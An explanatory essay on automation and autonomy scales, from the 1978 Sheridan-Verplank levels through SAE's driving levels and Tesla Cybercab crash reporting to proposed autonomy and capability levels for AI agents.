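# Levels of Automation as a Measure of AI Progress, and What Narrow Success Shows About General Competence

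## What a level of automation describes

A level of automation is a rank on a scale that describes how a person and a machine divide a task. At the bottom the person does all or nearly all of the work, and at the top the machine works alone. The National Academies' *Leveraging Unmanned Systems for Coast Guard Missions* (2020) describes this as the level of human versus computer control over a task, and adds that equipment and vehicle makers have drawn up levels to fit their own industries. *INSYTE* (Porter, Calinescu and colleagues, 2025) traces the first of these scales to factory floors in the 1950s and lists later ones from ten sectors, including shipping, health care and mining. The best known today is the driving scale from SAE, an engineers' standards body. Researchers have since proposed levels for AI agents, which use tools to take a series of actions toward a goal. A level is short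 and easy to announce, so people also use it to say how far AI has come.

A robotaxi carries passengers around one city with nobody at the wheel. A chatbot answers questions on almost any subject, but its user reads each answer and decides whether to rely on it. The robotaxi has the higher level of automation because no person does any of the driving, while the chatbot's user still does the last and perhaps the hardest part of the work. But the chatbot can do more kinds of things. The robotaxi can't draft a letter or explain a tax form, and its record in one city doesn't show whether it could drive in another.

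### Autonomy, capability and competence

The robotaxi has more autonomy, which is the extent to which people have set a system up to act without their involvement. The chatbot has more generality, which is the range of tasks a system can do. A third property, capability, is what a system is able to do, whether or not its operator allows it.

Autonomy is easily confused with capability, partly because the usual definitions make it sound like a skill. Porter and colleagues, for example, define it as a system's capacity to accomplish objectives independently of human operational control. But an operator can quickly grant or withdraw autonomy without changing the system's skills. If the chatbot is connected to an email account and allowed to send replies without review, it gains autonomy without learning anything. If the robotaxi company puts a safety driver back in the front seat after a crash,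 the car loses autonomy even though its software does not change.

Suppose the robotaxi completes 10,000 trips in its city without a collision. This is its performance, meaning its observed success on particular tasks under particular conditions. Competence is the underlying ability that would produce success across a wide range of tasks and conditions, which people infer rather than observe directly. The 10,000 trips have at least two possible explanations. The car may have learned to drive in general, or it may have learned to drive only in this city, with its junctions, mapped streets and mild winters. Similarly, a chatbot that passes an exam may understand the subject, or it may have met very similar questions in training.

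Transfer, meaning success that carries over from the tasks or conditions a system was built or trained for to other ones, helps to tell these explanations apart. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of ways to evaluate agents, repeats a claim that an agent trained on spatial tasks at the scale of centimetres, such as stitching a wound, will fail at tasks at the scale of kilometres, such as planning a city. That may well be right, but these tasks are so different that few people would have expected transfer between them. The disputed cases are much more alike, such as driving in one city and then in another with the same traffic law but more snow.

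### The ten levels of 1978

Most later scales descend from the ten-level scale in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978). That paper reviewed how people control undersea vehicles from a distance, particularly the vehicles' arms and sensors.

| Level | What the computer does | What the person still does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carries out a job that the person has worked out in full | Everything up to the handover |
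| 2 | Helps to work out the options | Chooses and acts |
| 3 | Helps to work out the options and suggests one | Chooses, and may ignore the suggestion |
| 4 | Selects an action | Decides whether to do it |
| 5 | Selects an action and carries it out on approval | Approves or refuses |
| 6 | Selects an action and announces it in time for a veto | Stops it, or lets it happen |
| 7 | Does the whole job and always reports afterwards | Reads the report |
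| 8 | Does the whole job and reports on request | Asks, if they think of it |
| 9 | Does the whole job and decides whether to report | Hears about it if the computer reports |
| 10 | Decides whether to do the job at all, does it, and decides whether to report | Hears about it if the computer reports |

The levels in the table differ in who proposes an action, who decides on it, who carries it out, and who is told about it. Definitions of the lowest level vary. In the version reproduced on Designing Buildings, a construction wiki, the person at level 1 hands the task to the computer to implement. In other versions, the computer gives no help at level 1, so two engineers who both say "level 1" may mean different machines.

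Suppose a mechanical arm on the seabed has to take a nut off a bolt and drop it in a box, with an operator on a ship above. At level 1, the operator works out every grip, turn and pull, and the computer makes the arm carry them out. At level 3, the computer finds two ways to grip the nut and recommends one, but the operator can use the other. At level 5, the computer chooses the grip and waits for the operator to press a button. At level 6, it tells the operator which grip it has chosen and goes ahead unless the operator stops it. At level 7, it puts the nut in the box and then reports what it did. At level 10, it also decides whether the nut should come off.

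The arm, the camera and the software that picks the grip could be identical at levels 5 and 6. The only difference is that when the operator does nothing, the arm waits at level 5 and moves at level 6. An engineer could make that change with one setting, and the system would then be at level 6 whether the change was reckless or justified.

### Ranks and arithmetic

The ten levels form an ordinal scale, which means the numbers give only their order. Level 6 involves less human control than level 5, and level 5 less than level 4, but the two gaps need not be the same size. For the seabed arm, two moves of two levels each can be quite unequal. Going from level 2 to level 4 moves the choice of action from the operator to the computer, which may take years of engineering. Going from level 7 to level 9 changes who decides whether the operator gets a report.

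This rules out both subtracting and averaging levels. If one company runs machines at levels 1 and 4 and a rival runs two at level 3, the averages are 2.5 and 3, so the rival looks more automated. If level 4 is then renamed level 9, the levels keep their order and the machines don't change, but the averages become 5 and 3, and the first company looks more automated. A comparison that depends on the labels can't be a fact about the machines. Counting the machines at level 3 or higher gives the same result under both sets of labels, because the count uses only the order.

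People sometimes average ranks anyway, and then have to correct the result. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) scores an AI agent 1, 2 or 3 on each of twelve dimensions of risk, such as how sensitive its data are and whether anyone can undo its actions, and takes the mean. An agent that scores 3 because nobody can undo its actions, and 1 on the other eleven dimensions, averages about 1.17, well below the threshold of 1.5 for medium risk. To prevent this, Liu and colleagues added a rule that any single 3 puts an agent in the high tier and any single 2 puts it in at least the medium tier. Only an agent that scores 1 on every dimension can then be in the low tier. The average is therefore redundant, because an agent's highest score determines its tier, and finding the highest score requires only knowing how the scores are ordered.

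### Splitting the task

A single rank also hides the fact that different parts of a task can be automated to different degrees. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), which revises Sheridan's own earlier work, divides a task into four functions and gives each its own level, from fully manual to fully automatic. The functions are acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and carrying out the decision. The heading of the paper's table of levels, which MITRE's *Automation in Aviation* reproduces, limits the table to "decision and action selection". Read that way, the old scale mostly describes the third function, deciding what to do.

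The chatbot is a good example of why the four functions should be rated separately. Suppose someone asks it whether two medicines are safe together. If it can search the web, it gathers and analyses the information with hardly any help, so its level of automation is high on the first two functions. On the decision, it offers a recommendation, which the user may ignore. On action, its level is the lowest, because the user chooses whether to take the pills. A single rating would fall somewhere in the middle and describe none of the four functions.

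Parasuraman and colleagues meant their model to help designers decide which functions to automate and how far. They warn that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. For a designer, a high level of automation is one option among several. A hospital, for example, might sensibly want software that reads every scan but makes no decisions. Using the scale as a measure of progress therefore requires the added assumption that more automation is better. Researchers also dispute whether the model describes real operators well. In a reply to the researcher Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree with him that models of this kind may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that their predictions often fail to match what happens there.

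### Adding the mission and the surroundings

The robotaxi rates near the top on all four functions. A washing machine does too, in a sense, since it checks the water, follows its programme and drains the drum while its owner is out. The scale is missing something, because it can't distinguish between the two machines.

Huang, Messina and Albus (2007), in *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework*, use the washing machine to make exactly this point. ALFUS came from a working group that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sponsored, made up of people who built, bought or tested unmanned vehicles. The group started out with levels of autonomy and ended up renaming its central concept "contextual autonomous capability". It scores a system on three axes:

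- Human independence is the nearest thing to a traditional level. On the framework's reference scale of 0 to 10, a person interacts with the machine for 66 to 95 percent of the time around level 1, for 6 to 35 percent around level 7, and for almost none of it at level 10.
- Mission complexity rises with things like tight time limits, required precision, adversaries, and the need to work with other machines.
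- Environmental complexity covers terrain, weather, light, radio interference and how fast the surroundings change.

Huang and colleagues remark that an ant and an unmanned vehicle might have the same number for autonomy in totally different contexts. The difficulty of a given stretch of ground also depends on the machine. A large vehicle crosses a ditch more easily than a small one but has more trouble with a narrow bridge.

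Huang and colleagues list three designs whose scores for mission, environment and independence, in that order, each sum to 15: (5, 5, 5), (2, 5, 8) and (7, 2, 6). The second does a simple job with little supervision, and the third does a demanding job in easy surroundings. The group left open whether the total meant anything, though its general view was that a single index oversimplifies. It also accepted that the gaps between consecutive levels of autonomy need not be constant, and that the point where human and machine share control equally need not fall in the middle of the scale. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the method, because each axis score is a weighted average of smaller ratings, some of them as rough as "low, medium, high".

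Even the three axes leave out how well the machine does the job. Huang and colleagues discuss a possible "hidden" fourth axis for the performer, but for now they expect whoever sets the mission to include tolerances, repeatability and safety margins in its goals. If the goals don't specify how reliable a vehicle must be, one that finishes nine missions in ten could get the same scores as one that finishes 999 in a thousand.

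Porter and colleagues take the splitting further, with eight dimensions that each run from 0 to 5. They separate breadth of function from depth, the diversity of the environment from its dynamism, and human intervention from human oversight. This allows 6⁸ combinations of scores, about 1.7 million, compared with six on a six-level ladder. But systems can't always be ranked this way, as they can with a single number. One system clearly outranks another only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. The robotaxi needs less human intervention and the chatbot has more breadth, so neither outranks the other, and which is further along depends on which dimension matters to the person comparing them.

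In practice companies and commentators do pick one, usually the level. But an operator can raise the level by removing an approval step, and a system can get much better while staying at the same level. Does a rising level then measure progress? And how much general competence does a system show by succeeding under limited conditions, such as in one city or in a chat window with a person checking?

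## How the driving levels are defined and assigned

Whether a rising level means progress depends partly on how a system gets its level. For cars, the rules are in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which engineers usually call J3016. The first edition, published in 2014, took most of its levels from Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute and added Level 5 at the top. SAE developed the 2021 edition with the International Organization for Standardization and had not replaced it as of March 2026. That edition's main changes, according to *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021), were a clearer line between Levels 3 and 4 and new terms for people who help a car from a distance.

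The levels apply to individual features, not to whole cars. One car can have cruise control at Level 1, motorway assistance at Level 2, a traffic-jam system at Level 3 and valet parking at Level 4. When the driver switches them all off, the same car is at Level 0. The phrase "a Level 4 car" is therefore imprecise unless only an automated system ever drives the car.

### The parts of the driving task

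The definitions are all based on the dynamic driving task, the real-time work of operating a vehicle in traffic. This includes split-second corrections to the steering and brakes, and choices such as when to overtake. It excludes decisions about whether, when and where to travel, so a satnav that picks the route automates none of it. SAE International lists six subtasks: steering, controlling speed, watching the surroundings and preparing a response, carrying out the response, planning manoeuvres, and making the car noticeable with lights, horn and signals.

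Object and event detection and response means watching for things that affect the drive and responding to them. Suppose a child runs out from between two parked cars. The driver or the system has to detect a moving object, recognise it as a child, work out that the car must brake, and then brake. A system can be very good at holding a lane and still be poor at this.

To count as driving automation, a system also has to do its part of the task continuously. Automatic emergency braking doesn't count, because it acts only for a moment. A car with only this feature is at Level 0, however many crashes the braking prevents. Old-fashioned cruise control doesn't count either, because it holds a speed without responding to traffic.

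Fallback is the response when the system fails or leaves its operating conditions. A person may carry on driving. Otherwise the person or the system brings the car to what SAE International calls a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that makes a crash less likely, such as on the hard shoulder with the hazard lights on. Fallback is a separate ability from driving, because a system might drive well in a queue of traffic but have no safe way to leave it after its radar fails.

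The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions that a feature's makers designed it for. One of the standard's examples is a lorry that carries parts from a port to a warehouse 30 miles away, by a fixed route and only in daylight. All the conditions have to hold at once, so the lorry is outside its ODD if it is on the right road at night.

### Five questions

The standard sorts features by asking which parts of the task the system performs. Tellis, in *CAMP Automated Vehicle Research (AVR) Project Deliverables*, which presents the work of a consortium of carmakers, puts much the same test as a flow chart:

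1. Does the feature continuously control steering or speed in response to what is around the car? If not, it is Level 0.
2. Does it control both at the same time? If not, it is Level 1.
3. Does the driver have to supervise it while it is working normally? If so, it is Level 2.
4. Does it rely on a person to take over when it can't continue normally? If so, it is Level 3.
5. Does it work only under certain conditions? If so, it is Level 4. If not, it is Level 5.

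The answers produce this division of work:

| Level | Name | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Fallback | Operating conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Driver does one, system the other | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
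| 3 | Conditional driving automation | System | System | A person who is ready to take over | Limited |
| 4 | High driving automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | Full driving automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

At Level 5, "unlimited" means that the system must handle any roads and weather that a typically skilled human driver could manage in that region of the world. It may pull over and wait in a white-out snowstorm, because a person would have to as well.

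### Three features, step by step

Ford's BlueCruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel, but that doesn't affect its level because none of the classification questions is about hands. It controls both steering and speed, so it gets past the first two questions. The driver still has to watch the road and detect hazards, so it is classified as Level 2. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode*, a report by US accident investigators, covers two crashes in which Ford cars running BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles at highway speed. Drivers were supposed to be watching for hazards of this kind.

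A traffic-jam system drives on motorways when traffic is dense. The Autopian's *Level 3 Autonomy Is Confusing Garbage* gives Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot as an example of a system whose maker claims Level 3. Such a system steers, controls speed, and monitors and responds to the road, so the driver can look away. If it reaches a crash scene it can't get around, it issues what SAE International calls a request to intervene and keeps driving for at least several seconds, and the driver takes the wheel and steers past the wreck. The system is Level 3 because it relies on the driver to take over when it can't continue.

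Tellis compares how a traffic-jam system would handle the same problem, such as debris fallen from a truck, at three levels of automation. At Level 2 the system needn't recognise the debris, because the driver should be watching. At Level 3 it has to recognise that it is reaching its limits, early enough for a driver who isn't watching to take over. At Level 4 it also has to find a safe place to stop and judge when handing over to the driver would be dangerous. Tellis says the sensing needed at Levels 3 and 4 is otherwise the same.

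A driverless robotaxi in one city does all the driving, and nobody in it supervises. If a part fails, the car turns on its hazard lights, pulls over and calls for help. It is Level 4 rather than Level 5 because it works only in that city.

Staff in a control room complicate the fourth question. Suppose the robotaxi stops for an object in its lane, and a remote worker looks through its cameras and tells it that the object is an empty bag. The car still does all the driving, so this is "remote assistance" and the feature stays at Level 4. But if the company relies on the worker to take the controls when the car fails, the worker provides the fallback, and the feature is Level 3. A passenger in the back seat could not tell which arrangement the company uses.

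### Assigned by the manufacturer

Manufacturers assign the levels, and the standard includes no test for checking them. SAE International says that no practical set of tests could conclusively establish a feature's level. A Level 3 and a Level 4 traffic-jam system could behave identically for a thousand hours in which nothing goes wrong, because they differ in what their makers have arranged to happen when something does. Seeing a car pull over by itself wouldn't show which level it has either, because some Level 3 systems can do that when there is an empty shoulder beside them.

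For the same reason, poor performance doesn't change a level. A Level 5 system that encounters a road it can't handle doesn't automatically drop to Level 4. If the driver of a Level 3 car falls asleep, the car is still Level 3, because the driver's role is still to be ready to take over. The level describes how the work is supposed to be divided, so a Level 4 system can drive worse than a Level 2 system.

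SAE International also says that the levels are nominal rather than ordinal, meaning that the numbers are only labels. It denies that Level 4 is "better" than Level 3 or uses more sophisticated technology, and it forbids fractions such as 2.5. SAE is right that the levels don't rank merit or sophistication, but they do form an ordered scale of who does what, since each step from Level 0 to Level 4 gives the system something that the driver used to do. SAE itself refers to "higher levels" and to "a step-wise progression" in the document.

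### The Cybercab in two crash files

Tesla's Cybercab shows how much can depend on the level a vehicle is assigned. It is a robotaxi without a steering wheel, an accelerator pedal or mirrors. Tesla put the first ones into service in Austin, Texas, in early September 2026, according to Los Angeles Times' *Tesla’s Cybercab launch triggers federal safety probe* (2026). The US road-safety agency, NHTSA, requires companies to report certain crashes and distinguishes between "automated driving systems", the standard's term for Levels 3 to 5, and Level 2 driver assistance.

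By late October both files included Cybercab crashes. AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* (2026) counts four in each. The four in the automated-driving file come from the robotaxi operation in Austin. All were at 5 mph or less, and one of the cars had a safety monitor aboard. The four in the Level 2 file involved Cybercabs that Tesla had fitted with steering wheels and staffed with test drivers. They happened in Austin, Tampa, Philadelphia and Lehi, Utah, and the fastest was at 53 mph. AutoGuide discloses that AI wrote its article and editors revised it, but UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight crashes in the US in two months* (2026), which relays a report by the news site Electrek, gives the same split.

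The same model of car can appear at two levels because the levels apply to features. If the cars outside Austin were running a driver-assistance feature that Tesla designed for supervised use, Level 2 is correct. But AutoGuide describes them as prototypes that Tesla uses for testing where it has no permit to run driverless cars. Under the standard, a feature that its maker intends to be Level 4 is Level 4 during testing too, even though a test driver supervises it and intervenes when necessary. If the test cars were running a version of the robotaxi software, their crashes were Level 4 crashes by the standard's definitions, even though they appear in the Level 2 file.

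That second reading seems more likely, since it would be odd to design a supervised feature for a car whose production version has no steering controls. The public record isn't enough to confirm this, because Tesla redacted its descriptions of all four crashes. The filing category may also reflect the agency's reporting rules rather than the standard.

The test drivers alone don't explain the Level 2 filings, because companies were filing crashes of supervised vehicles under automated driving well before the Cybercab existed. Espeland (2026) analysed crashes from NHTSA's automated-driving reports in *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)*. The great majority involved light vehicles such as cars. In 66 percent of the light-vehicle crashes from 2022, a safety driver was aboard and the automated system was still engaged at impact.

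A year earlier, Tesla had moved the supervisor in its Austin service from the driver's seat to the passenger seat, after which the system qualified as a higher level of automation for crash reporting, according to ArenaEV's *New data reveals how often Tesla's Robotaxis hit trouble*. Under J3016, the level depends on whether the design relies on the person to watch, so a change of seat isn't enough to change it. For example, if a person supervises a self-parking car by holding down a button on the key fob, J3016 treats that person as the driver and the feature as Level 2, whether the person is standing outside or sitting in the back.

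The choice of file affects what people conclude about safety. Both Cybercab crashes with reported injuries are in the Level 2 file, so anyone who read only the automated-driving file would miss them. The two files' counts also aren't directly comparable, because NHTSA requires companies to report some automated-driving crashes monthly, in addition to those they must report within five days.

### Two axes in one scale

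Tesla's and Waymo's robotaxis are both at Level 4, because neither can drive everywhere. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, uses converted ordinary cars that still have steering wheels. Tesla's Cybercab has no steering wheel, but that doesn't make it Level 5.

The fifth question fits awkwardly into the scale because it concerns where and when the system operates, while the first four concern who does what. SAE International acknowledges that a system's role and the conditions in which it performs that role are separate axes, and that the levels combine them into one scale "for simplicity".

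Level 4 therefore covers an enormous range. It includes driverless airport shuttles, which have run for decades on tracks closed to everyone else, and Waymo's robotaxi service, which the Los Angeles Times says operates in 14 cities. A company that expands from a shuttle on one street to taxis in every large city in the country stays at Level 4 throughout, even though almost all the difficulty lies in that expansion.

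A lower-level system can even be harder to build than a higher-level one. SAE International compares the enclosed shuttle with a Level 3 system that drives on open roads, in mixed traffic and bad weather. The Level 3 system is much harder to build, even though it needs a person for fallback and the shuttle doesn't.

The standard addresses this by combining the level with the ODD in a "usage specification", such as "Level 4, at low speed, in the centre of Austin". Companies and reporters usually give only the level. According to an article in Technology and Society, the taxonomy doesn't specify what the limits at Level 4 are, so the reader has to get them from the company.

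Even a complete ODD describes only where the maker intends a feature to work, and the feature may be able to work elsewhere. A company may keep its cars out of a district because they can't handle the junctions there, or because it expects few customers. Under the standard, a system that can drive on every road in the United States can also count as Level 5 if only legal or business reasons keep it from crossing into Canada.

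### Taking over without watching

At Level 3, the person in the driver's seat may stop watching the road but must be ready to take over when the system requests it. They then have to notice the request, look up, work out what is happening and act. Under the standard, the system should keep driving for "at least several seconds" in the meantime. At 100 km/h, a car travels about 28 metres each second.

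Sheridan, co-author of the 1978 scale, thinks this is a bad design target. Some drivers will miss the request, and others will notice it but misread the scene or doubt that they can handle it. Under the standard, a Level 3 system disengages "an appropriate time" after its request. If the driver hasn't responded by then, there may be nobody driving the car.

A short calculation shows what is at stake. Let *p* be the probability that the driver takes over in time, *a* the value of a successful takeover, *b* the value of the car's own attempt to reach a safe stop, and *c* the cost of a car that nobody controls. If the system switches off on schedule whatever the driver does, the expected value is

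*pa* − (1 − *p*)*c*.

If it keeps control until the driver has actually taken over, and otherwise tries to stop safely, the expected value is

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*.

Keeping control is better by (1 − *p*)(*b* + *c*). This is positive whenever the driver might not respond and the car's own attempt is better than having nobody in control. If drivers responded to 98 percent of requests, a system that switched off on schedule would leave 20 cars in every 1,000 with no one driving.

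The calculation assumes that *p* is the same for both designs, but it might not be, because drivers who know that the car will stop on its own may be slower to look up. Even so, switching off on schedule would be the better choice only if *p* fell a long way and the car's own stopping were much worse than a human takeover.

In the 2021 edition, SAE International partly answers this by distinguishing being receptive to an alert from monitoring. It compares the Level 3 driver to someone who hears a telephone or a fire alarm without having listened for it. The comparison covers noticing the request, but not having to understand a traffic scene and steer through it a few seconds later. Trained pilots failed at a comparable handover on Air France Flight 447 in 2009, when ice blocked the airspeed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The crew mishandled the controls until the aircraft stalled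 and fell into the Atlantic. Tellis, whose consortium's final report dates from 2016, concluded that a way of bringing the Level 3 driver's attention back still "requires invention".

The standard also allows, but doesn't require, a backup separate from the driving system that stops the car in its lane if the driver never responds to a request to take over. Sheridan proposed fixing the standard by either requiring the Level 3 system itself to handle an unanswered request or adding a level between 3 and 4 for systems that do.

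The 2021 text makes it harder to argue that a level is missing, because every feature now has a place. A feature is Level 4 if it can reach a safe stop whenever it needs to, even if it alerts the driver first, and Level 3 if it can do so only some of the time. But Level 3 then includes both a system that just switches off and one that nearly always parks itself safely, and the ban on fractional levels means the label can't distinguish them. Level 4 is also not always more useful to the owner, since a feature could qualify even if it pulled onto the shoulder every kilometre and waited for someone to drive back into traffic.

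SAE International's more general defence is that J3016 is a vocabulary, with no requirements or judgements about performance. SAE also warns in it against calling a feature unsafe merely because it is Level 3 instead of Level 4. This defence works to a point. Even if Level 3 systems are dangerous, J3016 only defines them and does not recommend building them. Sheridan's argument is then mainly a reason for carmakers and regulators to demand more than the definition does.

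### Whether the levels mislead the public

Philip Koopman, an engineer who works on the safety of automated vehicles, argues in PAVE's *Simplified Proposal for Vehicle Automation Modes* that people misunderstand and sometimes abuse the levels in public discussion, largely because the levels reflect an engineer's point of view rather than a driver's. He wants categories based on how people will use the vehicles.

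A driver mostly needs to know whether to watch the road and whether it is all right to fall asleep. Under the standard, the driver must watch at Levels 1 and 2, may look away but must stay awake at Level 3, and may sleep at Level 4 while the feature is engaged. The level numbers don't convey these rules. Going from Level 2 to Level 3 removes the duty to watch, but it sounds like no bigger a step than going from Level 1 to Level 2, which leaves that duty in place.

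Auto Innovators (2022), the US carmakers' trade association, also wrote to the standards body about "persistent confusion" among consumers and policymakers over the difference between Level 2 and Levels 3 to 5, particularly over what the person in the driver's seat is responsible for. The letter comes from an interested party and doesn't measure how many drivers are confused. But the association's members use the levels themselves, and they agree with Koopman about what people find confusing.

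Defending the levels as a vocabulary is a good reply to anyone who reads them as safety ratings. When the Cybercab went into service, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether Tesla had properly certified it under federal safety standards, according to the Los Angeles Times. Calling the car Level 4 doesn't help answer that question, and the standard that defines the levels has never included a claim that it would.

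It is a weaker reply to Koopman, who is complaining about the vocabulary itself. SAE International's guiding principles include being useful in "law, media, and public discourse", and its first stated purpose is to clarify the role of the human driver. If buyers hear "Level 2" and can't tell that they have to keep watching the road, the levels are failing at that purpose, however precise the definitions are. Adding the ODD would help an engineer or a regulator, but drivers would still need to be told to watch the road.

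## Autonomy levels for AI models and agents

The driving levels rank features that all do the same job, but a language model can draft a contract, fix a program or plan a holiday. Anyone who wants similar levels for AI in general first has to decide what to rank. They could rank how well a system performs compared with people, or how much its user still has to do. Since 2023, researchers and companies have tried both, sometimes on a single scale.

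### Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI

*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024), first released in 2023 as "Levels of AGI", proposed levels for progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system at least as capable as a human at most tasks. Morris and colleagues hoped these levels would make discussion of AGI clearer, as they thought the driving levels had done for cars. Their main table has two dimensions, performance and generality. Performance is how a system compares with people on a task, and generality is the range of tasks on which it performs that well.

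| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | Not applicable | Calculator software | Online marketplaces for human labour |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT in 2023 |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
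| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None |

The examples date from September 2023, and a later revision renamed Level 4, originally called "Virtuoso". The percentiles refer only to people who have the relevant skill. A system that translates Japanese at the 50th percentile matches the median Japanese translator, who translates Japanese far better than the average adult.

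To earn a general rating at a given level, a system has to perform at that level on most cognitive tasks. The chatbots of 2023 were Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics, so Morris and colleagues called them Emerging AGI.

A system's general rating depends on how many tasks count as "most". Suppose a test has 100 tasks. One system scores at the 99th percentile on 60 of them and at the level of an unskilled person on the other 40. A second scores at the 50th percentile on all 100. If "most" means a simple majority, the first system is Exceptional AGI and the second is only Competent. If it means at least 90 tasks, the first drops to Emerging and the second is still Competent, so their order reverses. Morris and colleagues expect the required share to be very high, though probably below 100 percent, but they don't give a number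 or supply the tasks, so a general rating is a matter of judgement until someone does.

"Levels of AGI" rates a system on what it can do, whether or not anyone has deployed it, because legal or social obstacles might keep a capable system off the market. The paper acknowledges that a system's performance in use can differ from its capability. It rates the image generator Dall-E 2 as Expert in principle but perhaps only Competent when most people used it, because they found it hard to write good prompts.

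Autonomy has a separate scale of six levels. At Level 0 the person works without AI. At Level 1 the AI is a tool for routine parts of the work, such as checking grammar. At Level 2 it is a consultant that does substantial tasks when asked, such as summarising a set of documents. At Level 3 it is an equal collaborator. At Level 4 it is an expert that leads the work while a person gives guidance, and at Level 5 it is a fully autonomous agent.

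Morris and colleagues argue that capability "unlocks" these levels but doesn't determine which one people should use. They expect an AI consultant to work well once it is an Emerging AGI or an Expert narrow system, and a fully autonomous agent to need Exceptional AGI or better. Designers can always choose a lower level. They point out that even if fully self-driving cars become common, driving instructors and examiners will still want less automated cars.

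The word "unlock" is a little misleading, because an owner can give full autonomy to a system that isn't ready for it. The paper's example of a Level 5 agent is an autonomous personal assistant, which it lists as "not yet unlocked". People now let coding agents work without approving any of their actions. This can be explained by the agents being good enough at coding, which is a more modest claim than saying they match the top 1 percent of skilled adults at most cognitive tasks. The framework allows for this, since Morris and colleagues say that a system with uneven abilities may unlock more autonomy on the tasks it does best.

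### Levels based on the user's role

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, separate autonomy from capability much more sharply. They treat an agent's autonomy as its developer's decision, regardless of what the agent can do, and name each level after what the user does.

To show that the level is a choice, they imagine one agent with the same model, tools and computer at all five levels. Its user asks for help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT's release.

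| Level | User's role | What the agent does | What the user does |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | Suggests searches, and summarises reports when asked | Plans and runs the research |
| L2 | Collaborator | Drafts a plan and does its share of the work | Edits the plan, does the rest, and can take over any part |
| L3 | Consultant | Leads the work and asks for advice | Comments and requests changes, but can't take over directly |
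| L4 | Approver | Works alone until it needs a password or a sign-off | Answers those requests |
| L5 | Observer | Produces the whole report | Reads the activity log, and can shut the agent off |

The names are easy to confuse with those of Morris and colleagues at DeepMind, who use "consultant" for the AI's role at Level 2. Here the consultant is the user at Level 3, where the agent is in charge.

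Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from agency, which depends on what an agent's tools let it do. An agent that can only use a calculator but runs all day in the background with nobody checking it has low agency and high autonomy. An agent that can browse, write and run code but keeps asking its user for feedback has high agency and low autonomy. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) defines a five-level scale for each and counts reversibility as part of agency. Requiring a person's approval to delete a database affects the agent's autonomy, but whether the data can be recovered depends on the action and the backups, not on the approval.

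Levels based on roles also depend on users knowing which role they have. Lassiter and Bent cite a study in which some participants misunderstood when they had to take over from an agent. Drivers of Level 2 cars have much the same problem.

### Profiles with several scales

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) adapts the driving levels most closely. Its autonomy scale runs from A.0, where the system acts only as its principal (the person or group in charge) dictates, to A.5, where it does everything without oversight. At A.2, the principal must be ready to take control at any time. At A.3, the system does most tasks alone but needs input on critical decisions. At A.4, it does all tasks alone "in certain circumstances", much as a Level 4 car drives itself only under limited conditions.

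They add three more scales. Efficacy combines how much an agent can change its environment with how consequential that environment is, so a program that makes trades rates higher than one that recommends them. Goal complexity rises when an agent has to break a goal into parts and balance them against each other. Generality runs from a single task to the full range of human cognitive work. Together the four ratings form a profile, as in these examples:

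| Scale | Waymo car | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | ChatGPT-3.5 | AlphaGo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A.4 | A.3 | A.2 | A.3 |
| Generality | G.2 | G.3 | G.3 | G.1 |
| Goal complexity | GC.4 | GC.4 | GC.3 | GC.2 |
| Efficacy | E.4 | E.3 | E.2 | E.1 |

The Waymo robotaxi scores higher than the chat models on autonomy and lower on generality, though all four systems are old or have changed since they were rated.

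The autonomy scale also has a problem, because its lower levels measure breadth as well as autonomy. A.1 is for a system that can do "a single automated task", and A.2 is for one that can do a range of them. AlphaGo only plays Go, so by a literal reading it belongs at A.1, but Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put it at A.3 because nobody oversees its moves. Their rating seems better, though it ignores the breadth part of the definition, which the generality scale already covers.

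They consider A.5, the top of the autonomy scale, undesirable unless the system is contained, limited in what it can do and reliably aligned with what people want.

### Capability and permission on separate scales

In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue for two ratings, one for capability and one for permission. They compare this to an experienced employee who may be able to sign a contract but still need a manager's approval. They all work at the oil company ExxonMobil and wanted a procedure that its risk reviewers could apply.

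| Level | Capability: what the system could do | Permission: what it may do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Return a result when called | Do one small task each time a person calls it |
| 2 | Reason well enough to advise | Advise, while people take every action |
| 3 | Plan and use tools to finish a set task | Act under supervision |
| 4 | Work out its own steps toward an open-ended goal | Pursue a goal within fixed limits, with nobody supervising each step |
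| 5 | Run an operation, monitor it and adapt | Run an operation under policies that people set beforehand |

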